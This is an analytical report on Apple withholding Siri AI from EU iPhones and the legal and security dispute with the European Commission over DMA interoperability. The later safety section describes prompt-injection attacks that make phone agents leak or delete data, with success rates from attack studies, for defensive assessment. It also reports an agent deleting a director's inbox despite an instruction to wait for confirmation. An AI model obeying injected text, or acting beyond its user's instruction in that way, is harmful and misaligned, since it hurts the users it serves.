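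According to Apple's guide for developers, *Requesting interoperability with iOS and iPadOS in the European Union*, the company checks whether the applicant provides services or hardware, whether iOS or iPadOS controls the feature, whether Apple's own products use it, and whether adequate access already exists. Apple says it treats outside requests and its own features alike when scheduling work. Developers choose whether their requests are public, partly public or confidential, so the 27 confidential closures are not in themselves evidence that Apple was hiding its reasons. Apple did not immediately reply when the German site heise asked about the FSFE findings.

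FSFE's count of zero is weaker evidence against Apple than it seems, because almost no accepted request could have been due by then. If a developer filed a simple request on 20 May 2025, the first day of the new procedure, the eligibility check and project plan could take until mid-August. Six months of development would then run to mid-February 2026, and Apple could release the result in either of the next two interim updates. Apple had longer for complex requests. Thirteen requests were still open when FSFE made its count, and some may yet succeed.

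The closures are stronger evidence. Apple had closed about three-quarters of the requests without a known new solution, and it made the first decision on each one. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the confidential cases were refusals, withdrawals or requests for something that already existed. These cases are unlikely to include a request that led to a new feature, however, because Apple has to publish technical documentation for what it builds. The tracker also does not cover developers who never applied. FSFE argues that the annual developer fee deters small projects and conflicts with the requirement that access be free.

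The count also leaves out the access Apple had to provide without a request. Digital Watch's *EU credits DMA as Apple opens iOS 26.3 to third-party accessories* reported that watches from other makers would be able to receive iPhone notifications in the EU, although only on one device at a time. Wolters Kluwer's writer, reviewing Apple's 2026 compliance report, saw a "fundamental rework" of the company's approach to interoperability. FSFE measured only what developers obtain when they ask for a feature that the Commission has not ordered Apple to open.

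On 11 May 2026 the Commission listed the mechanisms for requesting access among the DMA's benefits, according to Open Web Advocacy's *The Digital Markets Act is delivering real wins*. But Crofts (2026), in *Apple tells EU Commission it can’t get iPhone interoperability*, reported that Apple had refused a request the Commission's own IT services made through Apple's process.

### Why the new Siri was late everywhere

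Apple first presented the improved Siri in June 2024, promising an assistant that could draw on personal information, understand what was on the screen and act inside apps. In March 2025 it postponed those features worldwide, saying they were taking longer than expected. The dispute does not explain why the improved Siri took so long to appear in the United States.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that June that Apple had a working first version, but it was not reliable enough to release, so the company was moving Siri to a new architecture. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini. Apple released the finished assistant in September 2026, about 27 months after first showing it. Americans also waited that long, and the separate European delay began only with the September release.

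The postponement matters to the European dispute because Apple did much of the rebuilding after it knew that the Commission wanted access for competitors ready at launch. The Commission set out its expectation of "interoperability by design" in March 2025, the same month that Apple announced the delay and about 18 months before the release. It is difficult to design secure outside access to a system whose architecture is still changing, but Apple was not adding access to an old product that it had finished before the law applied.

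### The private talks

Little is known about what Apple and the Commission said to each other about the new Siri during these months. Apple did not disclose its proposal for an 18-month phase-in until June 2026, and no public record of the discussions is known from before then. Most of what is known comes from statements each side made afterwards, when both had a position to defend.

By this stage, gatekeepers were privately discussing every substantial business decision with the Commission and seeking its informal approval before acting in the EU, according to Wolters Kluwer's review. Apple's compliance report mentioned "ongoing constructive conversations", but these were about its fees for app developers.

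Apple's consultation response is the best evidence of its position going into the talks. Apple wanted to launch new features first and open them to competitors later, and it said the Commission insisted that competitors get access at launch. It also complained that the Commission had suggested telling competitors about planned features "months or years" before customers heard of them. That would be a serious demand on a company that keeps its products secret until launch, but a competitor can hardly have its own version ready on the same day without some advance notice.

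In January 2026 the European Commission took up the same question with Google, opening specification proceedings on how the company must give competing AI services access to Android features. By the time Apple presented Siri AI in June, it had good reason to expect that the Commission would apply Article 6(7) to AI assistants.

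## Apple's proposal and the Commission's refusal, June 2026

Apple presented Siri AI at its annual developers' conference on 8 June 2026 and explained during the opening presentation why iPhone and iPad owners in the EU would not get it. In a written statement the same day, Craig Federighi blamed the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively" for the lack of a European timeline. Siri AI would not be available in China either, for separate regulatory reasons that Apple mentioned in a footnote.

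### What Europeans would miss

| Platform | Siri AI in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone (iOS 27) | No | The Commission has designated iOS under the DMA |
| iPad (iPadOS 27) | No | The Commission has designated iPadOS |
| Apple Watch (watchOS 27) | No | The Watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI |
| Mac (macOS 27) | Yes | macOS is not a designated service |
| Vision Pro headset (visionOS 27) | Yes | visionOS is not a designated service |

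Early reports from MacRumors (*New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year*, 2026) and The Next Web wrongly listed the Apple Watch among the devices that would have Siri AI in the EU. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) correctly listed it with the iPhone and iPad among those that would not.

The missing functions include a new app for returning to earlier conversations, an expanded version of Visual Intelligence (which answers questions about what the camera or screen shows), built-in writing tools and a Siri mode in the iPhone's camera. Some need much more from other apps than others do. Searching every message on the phone requires the semantic index, but the ChatGPT app already has a list of past conversations. Apple withheld everything together and did not explain in its statement why it couldn't release the simpler parts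 separately.

Developers in the EU also cannot test or use the new Siri AI features for their iPhone, iPad and Watch apps. The restriction depends on where the developer is, so a company in Lisbon with mostly American customers cannot check on its own iPhones how Siri AI handles its app. *No Siri AI in EU* (2026), a collection of reactions compiled by the Mac developer Michael Tsai, quotes Simon B. Støvring, an app developer in the EU who found it hard to judge, without access to Siri AI, whether an app he might build would duplicate something Siri AI already does.

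### The Trusted System Agent

Apple said it had proposed to the Commission an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, through which other companies' assistants would safely get "the same features and capabilities as Siri AI" on devices in the EU.

The *Financial Times* gave a little more detail on 1 July, in a report quoted by Gruber (2026), who writes the blog Daring Fireball. The agent would be a layer of software between the data on the device and another company's AI model, so that the model could draw on personal information without full access to it. Apple had first proposed the idea in November 2025 and named it later. It had not built the agent and wanted assurances from the EU before starting.

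A competitor's assistant can do as much as Siri AI with access to less data only if the agent does part of the work. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT to send Anna the photo from last night's dinner, ChatGPT might pass the request to the agent, which would search the index and return a single photo. Or the agent might send the photo to Anna itself and confirm that it had done so, without giving ChatGPT the photo. In either case, ChatGPT would never get access to the rest of the photo library, and the user might not notice any difference from Siri.

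Vaguer requests are harder. The developer Kyle Howells, also quoted by Tsai, imagined asking for directions to the place where a friend had suggested swimming. A model has to work out which of the friend's messages is relevant. If Apple's agent does this, the answer is only as good as Apple's model, and a competitor gains little from having a better one. If the competitor's model does it, that model has to read the messages, which is what Apple wants to prevent. As a compromise, Apple's agent could return a dozen likely messages, but the right one might not be among them.

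The Commission's March 2025 decision on interoperability requests leaves room for an intermediary, provided that it works as well as Apple's own access. Whether the agent would pass that test depends on details that Apple never published:

- which kinds of data an assistant could request, and whether it would receive the original items or only answers about them
- whose model would interpret the user's request
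- whether a competing assistant could use the side button, respond to a spoken phrase or keep running in the background
- who would decide when the user has to confirm an action
- which companies would qualify, and what checks they would have to pass
- which functions would come first, and which last
- whether Siri AI would go through the agent as well

Tsai compared the agent to BrowserEngineKit, Apple's toolkit for browsers with their own engines, and was sceptical of a layer that Apple "doesn't itself rely on". If Siri AI also used the agent, any slowness or missing function would hurt Apple's own product, giving Apple a strong reason to fix it.

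Apple planned to launch Siri AI in the EU first and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. It did not say publicly when that period would begin, but if it began with the September release, it would have ended in March 2028. In an interview for *Apple wants Europe to blink* (Hart, 2026, The Verge), Friso Bostoen, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, questioned why Apple needed so long. He argued that Apple could have foreseen the duty to share and worked on access for competitors while developing Siri AI.

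The dates support Bostoen. If the 18 months were mostly development time and Apple had started when it first proposed the agent, it would have finished around May 2027, about eight months after the release. Much of the head start Apple wanted would therefore have come from waiting for the Commission's assurances. Gruber says Apple waited because it did not want to spend up to two years on a complex system for the EU alone, only to learn at the end that the Commission would not accept it. That is a reasonable commercial worry, but the wait would have delayed Apple's competitors while Siri AI was already on sale.

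### The Commission's answer

Thomas Regnier replied for the Commission at its regular press briefing on 9 June. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that he called the decision to delay Siri AI "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prohibits the company from introducing new products. The blog post *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* says that Apple had asked to be exempt from its interoperability duties for "at least 18 months". Regnier said this was not an option, because other assistants would not then have "an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users".

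Regnier is right that the law does not ban Apple from launching Siri AI. But a launch would have triggered the duty to share its features, and Apple had nothing ready to share. A release in September on Apple's terms would have exposed the company to a fine.

The point about an equal chance is also sound. ChatGPT and Gemini would still have been in the App Store, but without the index or the ability to act across apps. Millions of people could have become used to Siri AI before anyone else had a comparable product on the iPhone.

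Regnier overstated this in a later LinkedIn post, which Gruber (2026) reproduced in full. He wrote that under Apple's plan EU consumers could have chosen no AI agent other than Siri AI, which is wrong as worded because they can install others. He also promised that the DMA would make it possible to use another agent, but for now it does much less than that. As long as Apple keeps Siri AI off European iPhones, Article 6(7) gives competitors no claim to the new features, so the refusal leaves all assistants equally without deep access.

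Regnier said the Commission would not grant exemptions, "just like a police officer would not exempt" a driver from the speed limit. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, objected that a speed limit is fixed and clear, while the Commission keeps reassessing what gatekeepers must do. The criticism is fair when applied to the word "effective" in Article 6(7), which has no numerical definition, but less convincing on timing, since the article has no grace period.

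Other officials took the same position. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, would not compromise on the rules and blamed Apple for the decision, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). At a conference in Brussels the following week, Rita Wezenbeek, the Commission's director for online platforms, rejected the arguments about privacy, security and innovation. MLex quoted her as saying, "We understand that all arguments are used, but we're not convinced."

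### The same plan in different words

Apple's "gradual rollout" and Regnier's "exemption" refer to the same proposal. In both accounts, Siri AI would have been on European iPhones from the start, and competitors would have had to wait up to 18 months or longer for equal access. The terms differ because Apple was describing the agent's progress and Regnier the position of everyone waiting for it. The two accounts match on the timetable but differ on what happened in the talks, though Gruber concluded that Regnier's statement did not contradict Apple's in any way.

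Apple and the Commission disagree most sharply about how much Apple put forward. According to a Reuters report quoted in *No Siri AI in EU*, Apple said it had explained its plans for Siri AI and a technical proposal for secure access to the regulators about six months before the announcement. Gruber writes that Apple sent a team, including engineers, to Brussels that winter, and that Apple called the proposal quite detailed at a press briefing. A Commission official told the *Financial Times* that Apple had supplied no concrete proposal and few details beyond the general concept. The official said Apple had "focused on obtaining a green light to delay the compliance".

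Gruber finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record and the official did not. This is a weak reason, since a named spokesman, Ricardo Cardoso, made much the same claim, telling The Verge that "Apple did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions". His statement could be true even if Apple had submitted a detailed technical proposal, because that proposal might not have complied with the DMA.

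The Commission's accounts are also not fully consistent. Regnier spoke of "a few contacts" with Apple, and Cardoso of "regular contact". Regnier also said that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met essential EU privacy and security standards, according to Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026). This suggests that the Commission had examined something and found it inadequate, whereas the official quoted in the *Financial Times* suggested there had been too little to examine. Apple could settle much of this by publishing what it submitted, but it has not done so.

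It is also unclear whether the Commission objected to the agent or only to the delay. Apple wrote that the Commission "did not agree to any of Apple's proposals", which would be true in either case. Tsai pointed out that Apple never said the Commission had rejected the idea of an intermediary. The Commission's public statements in June were all about the 18 months. In Gruber's paraphrase of the exchange, Apple asked whether the agent would comply if Apple built it, and the Commission replied that it would answer only after Apple had built it and competitors had commented. This account supports Apple's complaint about uncertainty more than its claim of an outright refusal.

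Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, said the Commission was asking Apple to conduct "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of users. His claim has some merit if the Commission insisted on direct access to the data, but it is wrong if the Commission would accept a safe intermediary that was ready on launch day. Apple said in its statement that regulators wanted any AI system to have "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", but it cited no document in which they had demanded this.

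Apple promised in the statement to "continue working" to bring the features to the EU, but Joswiak told the French technology site Numerama that no Apple engineers were currently working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors. He told reporters, "We do not currently have a solution that we can engineer for." These statements would be consistent if Apple meant to keep talking and to resume engineering once it knew what the Commission would accept, but that would mean the 18 months of work had not yet begun.

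### Could Apple lawfully have launched first?

The DMA has two provisions for relief, so Regnier's claim that the EU will not give "any exemptions" is too broad. Neither Apple nor the Commission said in June that Apple had applied under either provision.

Article 9 allows a suspension when exceptional circumstances beyond the gatekeeper's control threaten the viability of its EU business. The Commission should decide within three months of receiving a complete request and can act provisionally in urgent cases. A suspension may go no further and last no longer than the threat requires, and the Commission must review it at least once a year. The Commission must also consider the effect on others, particularly consumers and smaller companies.

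Apple would fail both main conditions. The timing of its product launch is within its control. Complying with Article 6(7) does not threaten its European business, because Apple can avoid the new obligation by selling iPhones without Siri AI, as it has done since September.

Article 10 allows exemptions only on grounds of public health or public security, again with a three-month deadline and a yearly review. Apple could try to argue that hijacked assistants on tens of millions of phones would endanger public security as well as the phones' owners. But the danger would arise only if Apple chose to launch, so the Commission could answer that Apple already had a lawful way to prevent it.

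Without a suspension or an exemption, the text weighs against giving Apple a head start. Article 6(7) entitles competitors to the features that "are available" to the gatekeeper's own services, and has no transition period. The legislators included one in Article 7, on messaging services, which requires one-to-one chats to work across services first, group chats within two years of designation and calls within four. The Commission can extend those deadlines when a gatekeeper shows that it needs more time to make the connection effective and keep it secure. Apple asked for more time on much the same grounds, but the extension applies only to messaging.

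The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) calls this staggered timetable one of the "particularities" of Article 7. According to the report, gatekeepers must comply with the DMA "at all times" and by design. The Commission sent the report to the Council less than three weeks before Apple's announcement.

The integrity exception in Article 6(7) still offers some support for a phased launch. It could justify withholding a particular function for as long as a specific threat made this strictly necessary. It would be hard to use it to justify a general delay for every competitor, including those with strong security.

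A specification decision is more promising. The Commission has already used one to give Apple staged deadlines, and its annual report describes Apple as carrying out the March 2025 measures "on a rolling basis". Those deadlines applied to existing features, but Article 8 does not limit staged deadlines to such features. It requires the measures to be effective and proportionate in the gatekeeper's circumstances. The Commission could probably have ordered Apple to open Siri AI in stages. To that extent, "not an option" was a policy choice as well as a reading of the law. Competitors might have challenged such an order, however, because a decision that specifies how to comply is not supposed to excuse a gatekeeper from complying.

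Apple could also have used Article 8(3) to ask for a ruling on the agent before building it, which would have addressed its fear that the work would be wasted. If Apple had filed in November 2025 and the Commission had agreed to open proceedings by January, as it did in its case on Google's Android, Apple would have had an answer by July under the six-month limit.

If Apple preferred private talks, the procedure's drawbacks may explain why. The gatekeeper must supply a version of its plan that the Commission can show to other companies. Even without the most confidential parts, that version could have revealed a good deal about Siri AI months before the public heard of it. The resulting decision might also have required more than Apple was offering.

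An informal promise from the Commission to overlook the head start would have been quicker but less secure, because a competitor could still have complained about it. Under the DMA, gatekeepers may not stop businesses and users from raising breaches with public authorities, "including national courts".

The simplest lawful option would have been for Apple to release each part of Siri AI in the EU once competitors could use the same features, perhaps starting with questions about what is on the screen and adding actions across apps later. Apple would not have needed an exemption, because Siri would never have had access to features that competitors lacked. European users would have received a weaker assistant at first, and requests that combine several functions, like the one about Anna's photo, would have been the last to work. Neither Apple nor the Commission mentioned such a plan in June.

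### Reactions in June

Joswiak said the delay was "not some sort of effort for us to be punitive" and that Apple had worked very hard to avoid it. The release of Siri AI on the Mac and Vision Pro is some evidence for this, since Apple could have withheld it there too if it wanted to punish Europeans. Apple had also brought the agent to the Commission seven months before the announcement. But it had asked for the repeal of the DMA only two months before that, and critics read the June campaign as an attempt to pressure Brussels. Gruber (2026), who attended one of the briefings and largely shares Apple's view of the law, thought the company had never been so strident about it in public and saw no middle ground between the two positions.

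OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not known to have commented publicly on the plan that month, although their assistants would have been among those using the agent. Google and OpenAI had complicated interests. Google makes a competing assistant but also supplies technology for Siri AI, and it was facing its own proceedings over access to Android. OpenAI provides ChatGPT to Siri users under a 2024 partnership, and in May MacRumors cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was preparing for possible legal action against Apple over it.

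Developers were divided, though most of those whose comments Tsai collected sided with the Commission or at least doubted Apple. Tsai objected that Apple wanted to ship Siri AI on the promise of future openness. He noted that the App Store does not approve apps that break its rules on the developer's promise to comply later. Another contributor, Wojtek Pietrusiewicz, made a similar comparison, saying that when developers ask whether Apple would approve an idea, Apple tells them to build the app, submit it and see.

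Amy Worrall thought many Americans were missing the DMA's principle that a gatekeeper may not assume it is more trustworthy than other companies, so the user should decide whose AI can read their data. Howells wanted a prominent warning and then full access, because the data is his. Michael Sliwinski, founder of the task-management app Nozbe and an Apple customer for nearly two decades, wrote in *Is Apple making the European Union a scapegoat with Siri AI?* that he was increasingly disappointed by how Apple treats Europe.

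Jack Wellborn was more sympathetic to Apple. He accepted that it was acting partly out of "greed and spite" but also found the DMA's enforcement capricious. On iPhone Mirroring, he argued that critics never describe the obvious compliant solution because nobody knows of one. He also thought the Commission saw no duty to help gatekeepers design compliant features in advance. The Commission, however, says in its annual report that it discusses "every detail" of gatekeepers' compliance proposals with them, including changes that bring in AI features. If the talks about Siri AI went that way, it is hard to see how the two sides ended up disagreeing about whether there had been a detailed proposal.

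Digital-rights advocates and academics mostly criticised Apple. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Hart that the problem was Apple's refusal to open its software. Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, said that Apple was loosening its own long-standing privacy model to stay relevant in AI. Both said that no one could properly assess the agent while its design remained secret. Bostoen accepted that opening a platform carries real security risks, but noted that judges in Britain and the United States had recently been sceptical of Apple's arguments about them.

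Neither BEUC, which had defended the DMA the previous September, nor any other consumer organisation is known to have responded to the June refusal. European officials told the *Financial Times* that they had received hundreds of emails from consumers accusing Brussels of depriving Europeans of a new technology, and one said that a Commission spokesperson had received abusive messages, including several death threats. The emails show that Apple's explanation had persuaded some of its customers, but not what most iPhone owners in the EU thought, since people who were content with the old Siri or pleased with the Commission's decision had little reason to write.

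## Whether equal access for rival assistants would be unsafe

Apple's case for keeping Siri AI off European iPhones depends on a safety claim. In June, Apple said that under the Commission's reading of the DMA, any assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing control. Gadget Hacks noted that this is Apple's interpretation, not the Commission's stated position.

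Apple (2026) had argued the point at much greater length on 13 May, in a response to the Commission's draft rules for AI assistants on Google's Android. Apple acknowledged that the draft had no legal effect on iOS but was plainly worried that the Commission would apply the same approach there. The Commission softened the rules before adopting them in July, so some of Apple's objections concern measures that never took effect.

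Apple's argument has five premises:

- Equal access means letting a rival assistant read personal data from across the phone and act in other companies' apps.
- Any developer could claim this access, however dishonest or careless.
- Attackers can hijack AI assistants, and assistants also make serious mistakes on their own.
- Asking for consent does not protect users, because they cannot judge what they are agreeing to.
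- Only the maker of the operating system can enforce protections that bind every app, and the Commission would stop it from doing so.

There is good evidence that attackers can hijack assistants and that users agree to too much. Apple has much less support for its claims about what the DMA would force it to open and which protections it would have to give up.

### Dishonest companies, hijacked assistants and plain mistakes

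A dishonest provider could use an assistant to collect data for itself. Apple warned in its May response that messages, contacts and notifications can reveal a person's health, religion or finances, and that even the list of apps on a phone can identify the phone's owner. Apple cited SharkBot, malware that exploited an Android accessibility function to read other apps, intercept login codes and start bank transfers. The draft rules would have opened some sensitive features to "all apps", so a simple game could have requested continuous microphone access.

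Siri AI poses this risk only if Apple is untrustworthy. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* reported that Craig Federighi said in June that requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone". Outside researchers can check part of that promise.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, its guide to the Android rules, points out that competitors must still comply with EU data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for digital products. The threat of a fine should restrain OpenAI or Google, but it will do little to deter a fraudster who plans to disappear. Apple cites the Cyber Resilience Act to support its own position, because the Act requires products to limit openings for attackers and to process only the data they need.

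The Commission's Rita Wezenbeek called the security objection a "non-argument", according to MLex. She said data would go to "reputable search engines" under contractual safeguards. That assurance seems to concern Google's search data, which a different DMA duty covers. Article 6(7) protects all providers, so Apple would need some way to screen out disreputable ones.

Prompt injection can make an assistant act against its user even if the company that built it is honest. Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* describes two possible effects. The attacker might change the details of an action the user wanted, so that a photo goes to a stranger, or might make the assistant do something else entirely, such as delete the photo.

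Siri AI has the same weakness. In the talk, Apple's engineers explain that an attack could cause Siri to call an app's delete function, and they describe prompt injection as an unsolved research problem. In March 2025, when Apple postponed the improved Siri, the programmer Simon Willison called its planned abilities "the worst possible combination" for such attacks in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*.

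Fox News reported that researchers at RSAC Research manipulated the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence in 76% of 100 tests. The researchers told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4. The tests did not cover Siri AI, which uses newer models, and Scientific American noted in June 2026 that no independent researchers had yet tested the new assistant in real use.

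An assistant can also do damage without an attacker. Apple's May response describes how OpenClaw, an AI agent, deleted the email inbox of a director at Meta in February 2026. The director had told it to wait for confirmation, but the agent lost track of that instruction. Siri AI could make the same kind of mistake because it also relies on a language model to choose actions. Neither a provider's good intentions nor Apple's privacy record would prevent such a mistake.

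### What the attack tests measured

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. The user's request was always harmless, but the researchers planted malicious text where the agent would encounter it during the task, such as in emails, web pages, social media posts, calendar entries and the output of connected tools. They checked what had happened on the phone, for example whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. An AI judge classified the unclear cases, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92.1% of a sample of 76.

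| Agent | Tasks in which it reached the planted text | Carried out the attack, fully or partly | Resisted the attack and finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 124 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 106 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

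The percentages leave out tasks in which the agent never reached the planted text. MAI-UI-8B, which had the lowest attack rate, did not reach it in 53 of the 142 tasks. Its rate may be low partly because it was worse at using a phone.

These rates are high, but the agents had little protection. Chen and colleagues deliberately left extra safety instructions out of the main test. The models also date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

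*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five phone agents on 1,111 attack samples that used content posted by other people. All five were vulnerable, and the results varied much less between agents than between apps. Attacks succeeded at least 30% of the time in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, which prominently display posts and listings from strangers. WhatsApp and Telegram were less exposed. On this evidence, an assistant's safety depends more on what it reads than on whose model it uses, which would weaken any claim by Apple that its own assistant is safe and others are dangerous.

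Apple's May response reproduces a chart from a third study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026). For the study, 464 people in a public competition made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models as they used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attacker had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least.

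Those figures are not directly comparable with the 40% to 67% on Android. The competition counted every failed attempt by people still looking for a method, and attacks had to be concealed. On the other hand, the attackers could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually cannot.

Even a 0.5% success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 39% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a method that fails once will often fail again. But successful methods can spread, and attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

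In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training method affected its resistance more than its raw capability did. A rival company could therefore make its assistant much safer through training, though none of the 13 models was immune.

Other defences work outside the model. In its talk, Apple recommends marking untrusted text so that the model treats it with suspicion, but warns that a well-written attack can get around the marking. Checks on actions, such as Siri's confirmation prompts, are more dependable. The system decides when to ask by assessing the possible harm and what is happening on the device, and can also require the user to unlock the phone. If the user refuses, the action does not run, even if an attacker has fooled the model.

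Apple could presumably apply the same checks to actions that ChatGPT or Gemini requests. The checks might work less well, because a competitor's model could have read a malicious web page on its own servers without the iPhone detecting it. Apple could respond by asking users for confirmation more often, but it would have to justify treating rival assistants differently from Siri.

Confirmation also depends on the user paying attention. Apple cites a survey by Yuhao Wu and colleagues in which 205 people had to grant data permissions to AI agents. About 90% gave an agent more access than it needed, and when an agent falsely described unnecessary data as required, 78.2% shared it. These results are a strong reason not to rely on a single consent screen, whether for Siri AI or its competitors.

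### Three ways to let a rival send the photo

The request to send Anna the photo from last night's dinner shows why the form of access matters. Apple and the Commission have not published a detailed design for iOS, so the table describes how each form would probably work.

| Form of access | What the rival sees | What the user approves | What Apple controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the data | Contacts, the searchable index and the photo library, including everything unrelated to the dinner | Broad access, probably once during set-up | Which assistants qualify and how the consent request looks, but little afterwards |
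| Permission for each app or action | Anna's contact details, the photos the user has opened to it and the chat app's send action | Each app or type of action, and perhaps the finished message | The categories of permission, the risk checks and the timing of prompts |
| An intermediary such as the Trusted System Agent | The request, and then either one photo or a confirmation that the agent has sent it | The finished message, and perhaps use of the agent | The search, the data it returns, the action and the prompt |

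Direct access gives competitors the most freedom. ChatGPT could use its own model to work out which picture the user meant, possibly better than Siri could. But anyone who hijacked ChatGPT could reach everything it could. Apple objects that direct access would break the principle of least privilege, under which software gets only the data it needs for the task. The phone also holds other people's data, such as Anna's messages, and the user cannot consent on their behalf.

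Separate permissions would limit the damage. An assistant that could see only last night's photos could not leak last year's, and one without access to the banking app could not move money. The difficulty is how often users would be prompted. Apple says users would need frequent reminders of what they had allowed, but the draft Android rules would require Google to "refrain from adding friction", for instance through "unnecessary recurring prompts".

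The Commission has reason to be suspicious of prompts. Scott Morton (2026) writes in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the think tank Bruegel, that platforms have defeated users' choices in the past by piling on permissions and warnings. It would be sensible to start by giving every assistant the same prompts as Siri AI for the same action. If Siri AI asks once before sending Anna the photo, ChatGPT should normally have to ask once too.

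*No Siri AI in EU* adds that iPhone owners can already give outside apps a lot of access. An email app that uses AI can log in to the user's mail server and read and change messages. Michael Tsai, who wrote the piece, would rather let an assistant search the messages already on his phone, which Apple does not allow. Apple can fairly answer that a mail app reaches one account, whereas an assistant would combine many kinds of data into what its May response calls "a comprehensive map of a user's private life". That is a reason to limit how much one assistant can combine, which separate permissions would do.

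An intermediary would protect best against a dishonest provider, because most of the data would never leave Apple's control. Apple outlined such an intermediary in May, calling it a "trusted OS agent". A competing assistant would send it requests in ordinary language. The agent would limit the data it returned, withhold especially sensitive material, check each proposed action and ask the user to confirm where necessary. Apple said competitors could have "equivalent invocation methods", which suggests they might get something like Siri's side button or spoken phrase, but it did not promise either for iOS.

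It is less clear how well an intermediary would stop prompt injection. Apple's agent would also be an AI system, and searching for the photo could expose it to the same malicious messages. A hijacked ChatGPT could also send the agent a request that looked normal, such as sending the dinner photo to a different contact. Whether ChatGPT had been hijacked or had made an honest mistake, the agent would have no obvious reason to reject the request, so the user would have to notice the wrong name on the confirmation screen.

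Apple would also run a service that its competitors depended on. Scott Morton explains that the owner of an operating system benefits when rivals have worse access, even if its own assistant is no better. Apple's agent could respond slowly, fail to find the right photo or ask for more confirmations than Siri AI does, and Apple could give a plausible security reason each time. Tsai thought an intermediary would lock in both the limitations of Apple's technology and Apple's power as a gatekeeper. Even Gruber doubted that the agent would allow everything the Commission wanted on Android, such as unrestricted running in the background.

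Apple responds that the company responsible for the whole system has the means and the incentive to protect users, while an app developer may profit from their data. It opposed the draft's plan for independent vetting of assistants on Android, arguing that nobody would know whom to blame if a harmful app got through. It wrote that handing the job to an outsider "removes the referee from the pitch". But on its own devices, Apple would be vetting assistants that compete with Siri.

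The Commission had rejected a similar argument in its March 2025 decision on Apple's request process. It held that a gatekeeper cannot justify restrictions merely by saying that other companies cannot be trusted, because outsiders cannot verify that judgment, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). Apple could answer much of this objection by sending Siri AI's own requests through the agent and letting outsiders compare the results.

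### The argument from the Mac

Siri AI runs on Macs in the EU, and Macs are far more open than iPhones. Users can install software from almost anywhere and allow it to read files across the disk and control other programs. The blog post *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* found Apple's security argument unconvincing for this reason.

Apple used the OpenClaw incident as a warning about giving AI agents too much access, but the director involved had to run to a Mac mini, according to the Business Insider headline that Apple cites. Apple evidently considers the danger real, yet it still sells computers that let users take that risk.

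Still, the Mac is not evidence that equal access would be safe. The DMA does not require Apple to give competitors Siri AI's index or app actions there, so the arrangement Apple refuses on the iPhone is not being tested on the Mac. OpenClaw also does little to support the case for open access.

Apple's best reply is its account of how phones work. Because iOS isolates apps from one another, an attacker who takes over one normally can't reach the others. iOS also prevents one app from drawing over another, a trick that criminals on Android have used to steal bank passwords. Apple argues that people have become so used to this protection that they may not think of an individual app as a threat. A phone also has a microphone, a camera and a record of nearly everywhere its owner goes.

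These differences justify more caution on a phone, especially with live sensors and control of other apps. They are a weaker reason to withhold photos and messages, which many people keep on both their iPhone and their Mac. An assistant that leaked a conversation from a Mac would do the same harm as one that leaked it from an iPhone.

### Which safeguards the Commission would accept

Wezenbeek dismissed the security objection on the grounds that the DMA lets companies take the steps needed to protect their systems and users. Apple had some reason to doubt this, because the exception in Article 6(7) covers only "integrity", which the Commission's March 2025 decision had distinguished from security and privacy. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission concluded that the legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as justifications. A company that read the decision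 literally could reasonably worry that the Commission would reject a safeguard designed to protect privacy.

The July decision on Android was more accommodating, letting Google reserve five sensitive features for assistants that pass a certification. Google can require these assistants to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Wolters Kluwer calls this a blatant contradiction of the earlier decision, and suggests that the Commission now sees AI assistants as riskier than watches or headphones. If so, Apple was right about the risk, but its claim that the Commission would demand access "without the essential protections" is now much harder to defend. However, the decision binds only Google, and Apple has no equivalent ruling for iOS.

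Apple has not yet shown that it needs an intermediary. The law would require it to explain why narrower permissions, certification and the confirmation system it already uses for Siri would not be enough. The attack studies cannot settle this, because they tested agents and did not compare forms of access. Apple also cannot show that an agent it has not built would resist attacks better.

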